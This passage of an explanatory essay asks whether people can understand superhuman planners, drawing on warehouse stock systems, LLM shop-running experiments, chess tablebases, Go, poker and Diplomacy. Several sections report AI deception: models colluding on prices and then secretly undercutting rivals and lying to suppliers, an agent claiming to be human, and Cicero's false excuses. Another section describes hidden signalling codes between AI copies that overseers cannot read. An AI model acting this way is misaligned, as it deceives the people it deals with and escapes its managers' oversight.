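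The supplied structure helped. On Alibaba's past data, one training method without the two changes left products out of stock on a share of days about 10 percentage points higher than the same method with them, and kept goods about six days longer. In tests on artificial data, the base-stock form improved results in eight of nine comparisons, and helped most when engineers had tried only a few training set-ups. Alvo and colleagues found a similar benefit from designing a network to mirror the layout of a warehouse and its shops. With four samples of demand, it did better than a generic network with 256.

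These results suggest that learning systems need less data and computing time when they are given familiar ideas. A superintelligent planner might have enough of both to do without those ideas, but it could still arrive at the same rule, as the unaided networks did in the simplest problem.

Alibaba first tried *DeepStock* in July 2024 on a tenth of its imported products. These ran out of stock slightly less often than the rest and spent 9.5 fewer days in the warehouse. But Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, and some might have improved anyway. In April 2025 it extended the system to all imported products and 87 per cent of domestic ones. A simulation of the previous systems suggested that the change cut time in stock by one day for imported goods and two days for domestic ones, with no noticeable change in shortages. Alibaba estimated that this saved about 13.3 million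 yuan a year in capital costs. By October 2025 the system was placing orders for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

One of the largest tests of machine planning in real warehouses, at Alibaba, has produced a better-run version of a policy from the 1950s. Alibaba retrains the network about every six weeks, but the policy stays the same.

JD.com has tried a different approach, using language models that write out their plans. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that breaks a request, such as a sales plan for November, into small tasks and writes code for one simple operation at a time, such as filtering or sorting a table. An employee can check each step. The paper reports that the system cut weekly data work by about 40 per cent and raised the rate at which the company filled orders from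 stock by 2 to 3 per cent. These gains come from doing familiar analysis faster, so they are little evidence of what a planner would do if it weren't limited to steps people already use.

### Language models play the beer game

The Beer Distribution Game is a teaching exercise that Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain, and each week every player decides how much to order from the next one up. Players pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't fill. Deliveries take time, the players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

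People usually play the beer game badly. If customers want ten more cases and each player raises its order by 1.5 times the increase it sees, the retailer orders 15 extra cases, the wholesaler about 23, and the distributor about 34, and the factory makes about 51 extra. This growth in order swings along the supply chain is called the bullwhip effect. Players make it worse by forgetting about beer that is already on its way. A player who is 40 cases short orders 40, is still short a week later because nothing has arrived, orders 40 more, and ends up with 40 too many. A base-stock policy avoids this mistake because it counts goods in transit.

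In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had four copies of a language model play the four roles. They ran hundreds of games and compared the costs with those of more than 100 undergraduates at Georgia Tech. The best set-up, which used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, had costs up to 67 per cent lower than the students'. Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini beat the students even without special help. The older GPT-4o mini did much worse than the students, although the article's figures for models of that generation range from twice the students' costs to about ten times.

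The 67 per cent figure overstates the difference in skill. In that set-up, a central program shared selected data with the agents, and a fixed budget stopped them from placing panic orders. Most players never see the current week's customer demand in the ordinary game, and sharing that alone reduced Llama 4 Maverick's costs by about 25 per cent. The budget reduced them by 41 per cent. The students were also beginners at a game designed to induce mistakes.

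The newer models often used the order-up-to policy, another name for the base-stock rule, while older ones often couldn't give a coherent reason for their orders. This fits the expectation that better planners converge on textbook advice, but the textbooks were almost certainly in the newer models' training data. The beer game is about 70 years old, and business schools have published many explanations of how to play it, so the newer models may have recalled the standard answer rather than discovered it. The small networks that Maggiar and colleagues trained were not trained on any text, so their agreement with theory is better evidence of convergence, although their task was much narrower.

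An observer who recognised the policy still couldn't have predicted the results well. In identical games, total costs varied by between 13 and 46 per cent of the average, depending on the model. Llama 4 Maverick, which won with the best set-up, varied most without help. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) describes this as a new source of the bullwhip effect, because a model's orders can differ between runs even when demand and stock are the same. A clerk following a base-stock policy would place the same order every time. The models' unpredictability is a defect that has nothing to do with superior planning.

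### Shops run by language models

Running a shop allows many more moves than playing the beer game. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering goods by email and keeping the machine stocked. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this competently in its best run. In its shortest run, it failed to get its goods into the machine and searched the web for someone to contact in an emergency. It then warned an executive team of imminent "Critical Business Failure", declared the business closed, and emailed a protest when it found fees still coming out of the account. This behaviour was hard to predict, but it clearly did not come from a deep strategy.

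Later models are better at staying on task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and averages each model's score over five runs. But language models still don't reliably beat simple rules at stock control. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates a network of machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules, so managers baffled by a plan from one of those four would have done better to use the fixed rules instead.

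Some language models have also run real shops. Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI firms and related companies by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The models chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs' staff to fill the machines. One of these projects was in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet called Claudius ran a small shop.

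Claudius's instructions, which Willison quotes in his blog post *Project Vend*, said the shop could hold about 30 of each product and warned against ordering much more. Any restraint in its orders is therefore little evidence of what it would have worked out alone. Its worst mistakes involved people. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* report concluded that the company would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business, though Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests.

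The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* update of December 2025 covers newer models and a changed set-up. Claudius got software for keeping track of customers, and the project expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Because Anthropic kept changing the set-up, we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from a better planner. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained obstacles. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Claudius became profitable through a strategy people couldn't follow, and making fewer bad deals would probably have been enough.

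### How the winner won

In July 2026, Andon Labs had three AI models run competing vending machines on the same simulated San Francisco street for a simulated year, and let them email each other under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell a drink for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

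The gain from that cent could be large. Suppose each of the three machines sells 100 bottles at $2.15 and makes a profit of $65. If one machine cuts its price to $2.14 and every customer switches to it, it sells 300 bottles and makes $192, while the other two make nothing until they respond.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went further and won with an average final balance of $11,182, the highest of the three, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it made price agreements while secretly charging less, broke 11 of them in all, and lied to suppliers.

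Journalists could explain this strategy in a sentence or two, and economists have long known that members of a price-fixing ring are tempted to cheat. Once people had read the emails, they could easily recognise and follow the strategy. It was harder to predict, at least for the rival agents that signed the agreements, because Claude Opus 5 had hidden information from them. A manager who saw only the model's friendly emails and rising profits might have been just as mistaken about why it was doing well.

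People could name the winning strategy, which is unsurprising because these models learned about business largely from what people have written, and their record in running shops doesn't suggest that they are far better at it than a competent person. They could also make only the moves that Andon Labs had programmed. A planner in the beer game can't fix prices with rivals because there is nobody for it to write to. Once the simulation included email and rivals, the best stock rule was no longer enough on its own to earn the best score, and the company's managers would have needed to read the agent's correspondence as well as its orders.

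## What superhuman game play looks like to experts

The language models that ran shops were not obviously better at business than a competent person, so their records can't show what a far better planner's decisions would look like. But some game-playing programs are far better than people. Computers overtook the best chess players around the turn of the century and the best Go players in 2016, and experts have studied their moves ever since. In chess positions with only a few pieces left, computers can play perfectly.

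### Chess endings solved backwards

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the best move in every position with a small number of pieces. A program builds it backwards from checkmate. It lists every legal position and gives a zero to those in which Black is already checkmated. It then works outwards, giving each position a number N, the number of moves White needs to force mate:

White to move: N = 1 + the smallest N White can reach

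Black to move: N = the largest N Black can reach, once every reply has a number

Suppose Black has only two legal moves, and White can mate immediately after either. The program labels Black's position 1, the number of moves White needs to mate. It labels any position from which White can move to that one 2, unless White has a faster mate. The program repeats this until it can label no more positions. White can't force a win from any position left without a number.

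When White has a king and queen against a lone king, symmetry leaves ten squares to consider for Black's king, at most 60 for White's king and 62 for the queen. There are therefore at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, and White never needs more than ten moves to checkmate. Each extra piece multiplies the number of arrangements by roughly 60. *Op1*, an article from the chess website Lichess, counts about 420 trillion positions with seven pieces and 38 quadrillion with eight.

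The longest wins in these tables are much longer than anyone had expected on a nearly empty board. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) tracks the record for the longest win from five pieces to eight. Moves are counted either until checkmate or until White captures a piece or promotes a pawn and still has a won position, if that happens sooner.

| Pieces on the board | Longest known win, to checkmate | Longest known win, to a winning capture, promotion or checkmate |
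|---|---|---|
| 5 | 115 moves | 115 moves |
| 6 | 262 moves | 243 moves |
| 7 | 549 moves | 517 moves |
| 8 | not known | 584 moves |

Many people had guessed that some eight-piece ending would take more than 1,000 moves to win. Marc Bourzutschky, the physicist who found the 584-move win, searched all the eight-piece endings without pawns, so a longer win may exist in those with pawns. Most of these wins would not count in a tournament, because either player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

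Tim Krabbé, a Dutch writer and strong chess player, published the 262-move win in 2000. He found it eerie to play through, and thought a grandmaster would understand it no better than someone who had learned the game the day before. When the 549-move win appeared, he counted at least 1,000 individual moves by White and Black that he could never understand. He picked five positions from it, 100 moves apart, and could see no way to order them. Black even seemed to have more freedom after 400 moves than after 200.

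A player who understood White's strategy should be able to say which of two positions was closer to winning, so this is a good practical test of whether someone can follow the plan. Krabbé couldn't do it, even though he could see every move. A computer can still check the win easily, by confirming that each position's count of moves to the win is consistent with the counts for the positions one move away.

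Tablebases have also overturned expert advice. In 1851 two leading analysts, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling, published a defence they thought would let a lone knight hold out against two bishops. Tablebases show that the bishops generally win, although it can take them 78 moves.

Experts also go wrong in positions from real games. Lichess describes an ending that Tigran Petrosian, a former world champion, drew with Viktor Korchnoi in 1976, although the tables show that Petrosian could have won. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish that only one move, a bishop retreat into the corner, would have saved Black in a famous game from the 1984 world championship match. These examples show that strong players can fail to find the best move, but not that they couldn't have followed an explanation of it.

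### Whether the long wins have reasons

The online discussion of superintelligence suggested that such a win works only because of the complete list of continuations. If so, no smaller idea, such as attacking two pieces at once, explains it. One participant replied that the tables show what exhaustive search can do and are not evidence about intelligence.

Ordinary chess programs provide some support for the reply. They search a limited number of moves ahead and evaluate the resulting positions, much as a person does, but far better. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* gives an ending that Black can win. Despite its superhuman judgement, a program without the larger tablebases misses the win. It rates Black as only slightly better and may shuffle its pieces for the next hundred moves.

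But a planner can use both methods. If the pump company's planner can solve part of its job exhaustively, such as one lorry's delivery route, it will presumably do so. The managers will find the answer just as hard to explain, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

The long wins may also have explanations that nobody has found. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* recalls that Peter Leko, later a challenger for the world championship, worked out a winning method as a boy while lying in bed in the dark, then played it flawlessly against the computer. Guy Haworth, who studies chess endings, hoped that people might explain even the record wins by chess principles, but Krabbé was doubtful ("Very perhaps, I'm afraid").

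The tables do contain a lot of regularity. The most compact seven-piece set takes about 18 terabytes, or roughly a third of a bit per position, whereas a list of coin tosses would need a whole bit per toss. But a pattern that helps a computer store a file may be useless to a player. Nobody has proved that the 549-move win lacks a short explanation, but it remains one of the best candidates for an opaque plan that anyone can inspect.

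### Move 37

Go is far too large for a tablebase. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, four games to one.

In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to limit its influence. Go teachers told their students to play this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which gave Lee more room along the side in exchange for influence in the centre. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that the engineers afterwards estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have chosen the move.

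Experts did not predict AlphaGo's move, and many did not recognise it as a good one when they saw it. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts by AI researchers, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made an error. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, says the commentator there paused, taken aback, and people in the room spent an hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo was planning.

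Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’*, a Korean newspaper article on the match's tenth anniversary, reports DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis's account that people first took move 37 for a mistake and later saw that it had decided the game. Silver says Go players now consider it reasonable. Both men helped build AlphaGo and have reason to tell the story this way, but Lee also said at the time that the move had convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

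So move 37 surprised experts, who struggled to interpret it at first but understood it with time. The move came from a simple learning procedure, and Dean largely agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program".

The players who suspected a mistake had good reason to, because superhuman programs do make mistakes that people can see. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example from Stockfish, a chess program rated about 3,700, compared with 2,882 for the highest-rated human ever. White has extra pieces but no way to break through Black's defences, and a beginner can see that the game will be a draw. Stockfish evaluates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the fifty-move rule. A commenter pointed out that such positions are rare, and that code to detect them hasn't so far added enough strength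 to justify the extra complexity.

An expert who disagrees with a far stronger planner will therefore usually be wrong. But Move 37 and Stockfish's error could look equally odd to someone seeing them for the first time, and the machine is more likely to be right than the expert only in the kinds of position where it has already been shown to play better.

### What AlphaGo Zero kept and what it dropped

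AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. In 2017 DeepMind trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and played against itself for 40 days. A smaller version, trained for about three days, won all 100 games against the program that had defeated Lee.

Go players memorise *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board that earlier players refined over centuries. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy but still found the joseki that people play. The sequences were in the books because they suit the game, so a good enough learner could find them by itself. Someone who expects textbook advice from the pump company's planner would predict this kind of result.

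As AlphaGo Zero kept improving, it dropped some of the sequences it had played earlier. One of these begins with a knight's-move pincer, which attacks a stone in the corner from the side. AlphaGo Zero replaced that sequence with a variation of its own. Silver says that professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences and that these have become the norm in top-level play.

AlphaGo Zero went through a stage of training in which it played human joseki, the standard corner sequences, and then moved past it. Someone who had stopped the training at that stage might have concluded that strong play and human play were the same thing. The stock-ordering networks that rediscovered the base-stock policy won't improve on it in the simplest problem, because theorists have proved that no better policy exists. In problems without such a proof, a planner that gives textbook advice this year may give different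 advice after another year of training.

Much smaller systems have also rediscovered strategies that humans already knew. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Dharna and colleagues describe a learning method called LOLA, in which each player considers how its moves will change what the other learns. Players using LOLA arrived at tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy of cooperating first and then betraying only a player who betrays you.

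A later method, M-FOS, arrived at a less friendly strategy called extortion. Suppose that each player earns 1 point a round when both keep betraying each other. An extortionist can play so that

its average − 1 = 3 × (the other player's average − 1)

If the other player raises their average from 1 to 1.5, the extortionist's rises from 1 to 2.5. Theorists published this strategy in 2012, only about a decade before M-FOS found it. If M-FOS had found it first, extortion would have looked alien, although people could have understood it just as well.

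### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

Experts can judge a program's moves without knowing whether it chose them for anything like a human reason. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human ideas inside AlphaZero. DeepMind trained the program only by having it play chess against itself, so any human ideas in it must have come from playing the game.

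A neural network turns the board into a series of layers, each a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took ideas that older chess programs already define precisely, from the presence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to the mobility of the pieces. For each idea, they looked for a weighted sum of the activations in one layer that matched its value across a large set of positions:

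estimate = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

In this linear probe, the a's are activations, the w's are weights, most of them zero, and b is a constant. The researchers also fitted a probe to the plain board description that the network receives as input. If the activations gave a better estimate than the board description, the network had already partly calculated the idea.

Researchers used probes to look for human chess ideas in every layer of AlphaZero's network at many stages of training. The probes recovered many of these ideas, often more accurately from the network's activations than from the board. Many ideas appeared at about the same early point in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. At first, the number and value of the pieces largely accounted for how it rated a position. King safety and mobility became important later.

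A second training run developed in a very similar way, which suggests that the game itself leads a learner towards these ideas. But AlphaZero's progress did not retrace human chess history. The researchers compared its opening moves with those of top players over time and found notable differences.

A probe shows only that an activation varies with an idea, not that the network uses the idea to choose a move. Similarly, a probe might find the day of the week inside the network that orders the pump company's motors, even if the day never affected an order. The estimates were also incomplete, and a probe can find only ideas that somebody thought to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports features in AlphaZero's games that human games lack, and its researchers asked four grandmasters to study some of them.

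AlphaZero reaches superhuman strength only when it combines its neural network with a search through possible continuations. A player might recognise every idea the network uses to judge positions and still be unable to say why the search selected a particular move after comparing thousands of continuations.

### Poker bets that looked like blunders

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, so a good plan includes bluffing. Libratus, a program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017. It won even though the team gave the professionals a record every evening of all the cards Libratus had held that day.

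Brown recalls that Libratus's enormous bets gave the professionals particular trouble. With $100 in the pot, a professional might have bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if feeling adventurous, but Libratus would sometimes bet about $10,000. Good players had avoided such overbets because they associated them with bad players, who bet everything for no reason.

A short calculation shows why they can work. Suppose the pot holds 100 dollars, and a player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. Her opponent shouldn't be able to gain by always calling her bet or by always folding. To achieve this, she must mix in the right number of bluffs:

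bluffs for each strong hand = bet / (pot + bet)

If she bets 100 dollars into the 100-dollar pot, she can bluff five times for every ten strong hands. An opponent who always calls will win 200 dollars five times and lose 100 dollars ten times, so he breaks even. She nets 1,500 dollars over the 15 hands, as much as if she had won the pot every time. If she bets 10,000 dollars, she can bluff almost ten times for every ten strong hands, and her total rises to about 1,990 dollars.

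This works only if her strong hands are almost unbeatable and she bluffs about as often as the formula requires. Otherwise, an overbet is the blunder it appears to be. Brown says professionals have since adopted the technique and train with similar programs. Pluribus, his later program with Sandholm, extended the strategy to six-player games and also beat professionals.

Poker theory already included the idea of balancing bluffs against strong hands, but Libratus applied it to bets that experts had ruled out by habit. Good stock managers may have similar habits. If only bad managers order more of a part that is already plentiful, a good manager may never learn when doing so is worthwhile.

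### Diplomacy and the meaning of a signal

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate, write down their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. In the Gunboat version, players can't talk and have to guess each other's intentions from the moves. In 2022 Meta introduced Diplodocus, a program for the Gunboat version, and Cicero, which played the full game and negotiated in English.

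Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, described to Dharna and colleagues how the two programs played. Diplodocus often did things that experienced players avoid. As Germany, usually a land power, it built a navy and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. Most players controlling France didn't attack, because they saw no threat from a German fleet. As England, it once abandoned its entire homeland, so it could build no new units, but it then fought its way back and finished in an extremely strong position.

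Zijlstra could understand these plans and adopted parts of them. When under attack, he now tries to capture regions that are easy to defend rather than protect his home no matter what. He suspects that playing the full German opening would improve his average, but he still doesn't play it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might have done well in.

Suppose a cautious opening earns 30 points in every game, while a reckless one earns 80 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The reckless opening averages 40 points, so a program trained to maximise its average will choose it. An expert who refuses to play it may understand it but prefer a guaranteed score. Similarly, the pump company's managers could find a plan strange because it accepts a risk of ruin that they would not.

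In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and moved into Austrian territory, which a Gunboat player would normally take as a declaration of war. It then repeatedly gave Zijlstra's Austrian units support they didn't need. He took this as a sign of cooperation and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus immediately attacked and crippled his position.

The useless support worked as a signal because Gunboat players commonly read such moves as an offer of friendship. Diplodocus had learned partly from human games, so it could use a signal that Zijlstra would recognise. A program that had played only against copies of itself would have had no reason to settle on the same signal.

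Suppose copies of one planner run all the pump company's warehouses, and whenever a lorry will be late, the sending warehouse orders 17 extra bolts to warn the others. A manager could study the bolt market for years and find no reason for the number, because any other unusual number would have worked as well if every copy used it. If two copies were trained separately and each chose one of ten signals at random, they would agree one time in ten.

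Such a plan baffles outsiders because they don't know the code, just as a visitor might not know which side of the road a country drives on. The baffling part needs no deep reasoning and can be explained in one honest sentence. But people have to discover that there is a code before they can ask what it means, and getting better at managing stock won't help them discover it.

Cicero is a more ordinary example of hidden intentions. Its designers trained it not to send messages about false plans, and a filter blocked messages that would put it at a disadvantage. As a result, it often sent nothing when it was about to betray another player. If it had annoyed someone it still planned to work with, it might apologise the next turn and say it hadn't seen their message in time. People had probably made the same excuse in the games it learned from, and other players often accepted it.

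### Four reasons for a baffling move

These cases differ mainly in how much an explanation helps.

| Reason the move puzzled people | Example | What an explanation can do |
|---|---|---|
| It applied a known principle in a surprising setting | Libratus's overbets | Show that the old reasoning covers the new case |
| It relied on an idea experts didn't have | Move 37; AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences | Teach the idea, sometimes over several years |
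| It followed a convention outsiders didn't share | The order for 17 bolts | Supply the missing code in a sentence |
| It has no known short reason | The 549-move win | List the possible continuations, which no person could survey |

Some cases could move to another row. If somebody finds a principle behind the long chess wins, those wins will count as an idea experts didn't have. People may also not fully understand Move 37, since a Go player who has come to see a fifth-line shoulder hit as reasonable can't necessarily tell when AlphaGo would play one.

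People eventually understood most of the famous moves, but this may be mainly because moves that get explained are more likely to become famous. Dharna and colleagues collected their accounts largely from the researchers involved, who tend to remember surprises that turned out to make sense. People rarely talk about the many slightly odd moves that experts never got round to explaining.

### From the board to the factory

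Go and chess experts are unusually well placed to understand a machine's play. They share a precise vocabulary, and they can replay any game, try another move and see how much lower the program scores it. McGrath and colleagues could look for the concept of king safety inside a chess program because programmers had already written formulas for it. The pump company's managers would have a less precise vocabulary and no way to rerun last year with a different supplier.

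The lack of reruns would hold the planner back as well. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games under exact rules and learn for certain who won each one. A company can simulate its business, but the simulation will be wrong in ways nobody has noticed, so the planner may gain less of an advantage from practice. On the other hand, a planner with a budget and an email account can act in ways its managers have never listed, whereas AlphaGo could only place a stone on an empty point.

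The skill gap between machines and people may also be much larger in the real world than in board games. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs, by two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that before the match he said it was "currently impossible" to beat an AI in an even game. Three games are a rough measure, but they suggest the best person is close enough to the best machine for a modest head start to matter. Experts who can understand the moves of a player two stones stronger might not understand those of a player twenty stones stronger, if it is possible to be that strong.

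Small mistakes also matter more in chess than in many businesses. In a long tablebase win, sometimes only one move keeps the win, and the second-best move leads to a draw. A player who rejected the winning move because she didn't understand it would lose her winning position. In stock control, many order sizes cost almost the same, so a manager can often replace a baffling order with a familiar one at little extra cost. A firm bidding for a single large contract, or an army in a war, is more like the chess player, because the second-best plan may achieve nothing.

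## Whether people can learn what machines have found

Go players took years to get used to AlphaGo's move 37, but their stories about it don't show how much any of them learned. Researchers can measure learning by testing people on similar problems before and after a machine teaches them.

Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, proposed a standard for this in 1988. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out his three grades of machine learning:

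- Weak: the system's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- Strong: the system also writes out what it has learned in symbols, for example as a rule.
- Ultra-strong: the system also gets the rule across to people, who then do better than people who studied only the data.

*Learning to Play* (2026) puts AlphaGo in the weak grade. A network that orders motors without providing an explanation would belong there too, however much money it saved. To show ultra-strong learning, the pump company would have to compare two groups of clerks. One group would get the sales records and the rule "top up to 500", and the other would get only the records. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether the clerks had learned from the machine or worked things out for themselves.

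### When an explanation does harm

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton and colleagues were the first to demonstrate ultra-strong learning in an experiment, in which rules that a machine had learned helped people classify examples.

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Lun Ai and colleagues tested whether rules written by a machine help or harm people learning simple two-player games. Compared with people who taught themselves, learners given the rules did significantly better when the rules fitted within what the researchers call a cognitive window, and significantly worse when they fell outside it.

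The idea of a window also comes from Michie. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes it as a limit on what people can comprehend, set by how much the brain can store and compute. Suppose a planner gives a clerk a correct ordering rule that depends on the size and arrival date of twelve shipments. If he tries to apply it in his head, he may order worse than a colleague who restocks by eye. A full and honest explanation can therefore leave someone worse off than no explanation. These games were simple, though, and experts with years to study a rule might master one that a beginner can't learn in an afternoon.

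### Looking for ideas nobody has named

The most ambitious attempt to teach experts something new used the chess program AlphaZero. The study appeared first as a preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, and then in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

McGrath and colleagues had started with human ideas, such as king safety, and looked for them inside AlphaZero's network. Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas that had no name, so they started with the moves AlphaZero chose. They collected positions in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, picked different moves. These positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

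In each position, AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and rejects others. As in a linear probe, the researchers looked for a weighted sum of the network's activations, but this one had to score the chosen line higher than the rejected ones at every step.

Suppose there were only three activations, with values of 2, 5 and 1 after the preferred move and 2, 1 and 4 after the rejected one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 would give scores of 5 and 1, so the second activation alone would separate the two moves. The real layers have thousands of activations, and many weightings could separate one pair of lines. The researchers therefore compared the preferred line with several rejected ones, branching off at different points, and kept the weights as small and few as possible. They called each set of weights a concept.

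Many of these concepts might have been useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they tried to teach each concept to a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than one in five of the concept's positions. A concept passed only if the student did better on new examples of it after training on other examples than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

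The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept by combining patterns from grandmasters' games, and then patterns from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters who all hold or have held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. After the players had tried the puzzles, the researchers showed them the lines AlphaZero would have played, without naming or describing the concepts. The players then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts and scored a point each time they found AlphaZero's move.

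| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | New puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 13 puzzles (25 per cent) before any teaching and 47 per cent afterwards. Because they solved those 13 without help, some of the puzzles did not need an idea that was new to them.

The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. On average, they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, a measure of how far chance could have shifted it. But their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than they suggest. They call the study a proof of concept and say they would need a larger one to draw firm conclusions.

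The paper describes no control group of players who practised without the lessons. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, the second set may still have been easier by chance. The first round may also have taught the players to expect strange moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with elite players, who look for non-obvious ideas all the time.

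A better test would show some grandmasters AlphaZero's play in positions chosen at random. The researchers had already made this comparison with the student network, which improved much less when it trained on random positions. Without the same comparison for people, the experiment doesn't meet Michie's ultra-strong standard.

### Whether finding the move means understanding it

The second set of puzzles was new, so the players couldn't repeat answers they had seen. But matching AlphaZero's move only requires predicting it, and a player might do that by noticing that the program tends to play quiet moves. The players' comments are better evidence that they followed its plans.

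In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more advanced square, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move drew the pawn forward, which weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

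A club player could follow that explanation, but it is harder to say what this position has in common with the others that illustrate the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces, but they admit the exact connection isn't clear. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, so he may have picked up something the researchers couldn't put into words. People often have skills they can't explain. For example, a native speaker can tell that a sentence is wrong without knowing the rule it breaks.

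A pump company manager with this kind of skill might recognise a good order but would struggle to explain to an auditor why it was good.

### The ideas that never reached the players

Out of 1,000 starting concepts, about 24 would pass the teaching test, and about 17 of those would also pass the novelty test. The grandmasters' success therefore shows that people can learn some of a superhuman program's concepts, but it doesn't show what share.

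The discarded concepts weren't necessarily profound. Some may have applied to only one position, and so contained nothing to teach. The student was also a poor substitute for a person because it had the same design as AlphaZero. It might have learned concepts that people can't, which could be why the players made no progress on five of the 13. People might also have learned some of the concepts that the student failed to learn.

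More time might have helped as well. The grandmasters had a fixed time for study and couldn't try a different move to see how AlphaZero would reply. The search for concepts covered only those that a simple weighted sum can represent, and AlphaZero may have others.

### Professional Go since AlphaGo

Records of professional Go provide a much larger test, though nobody controlled the conditions. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to estimate each player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move KataGo would have chosen:

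quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

A Go player's move can be scored as 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it gives up compared with the move the program KataGo would make. If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 per cent, the player's move scores 97. By this measure, the quality of professional play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017.

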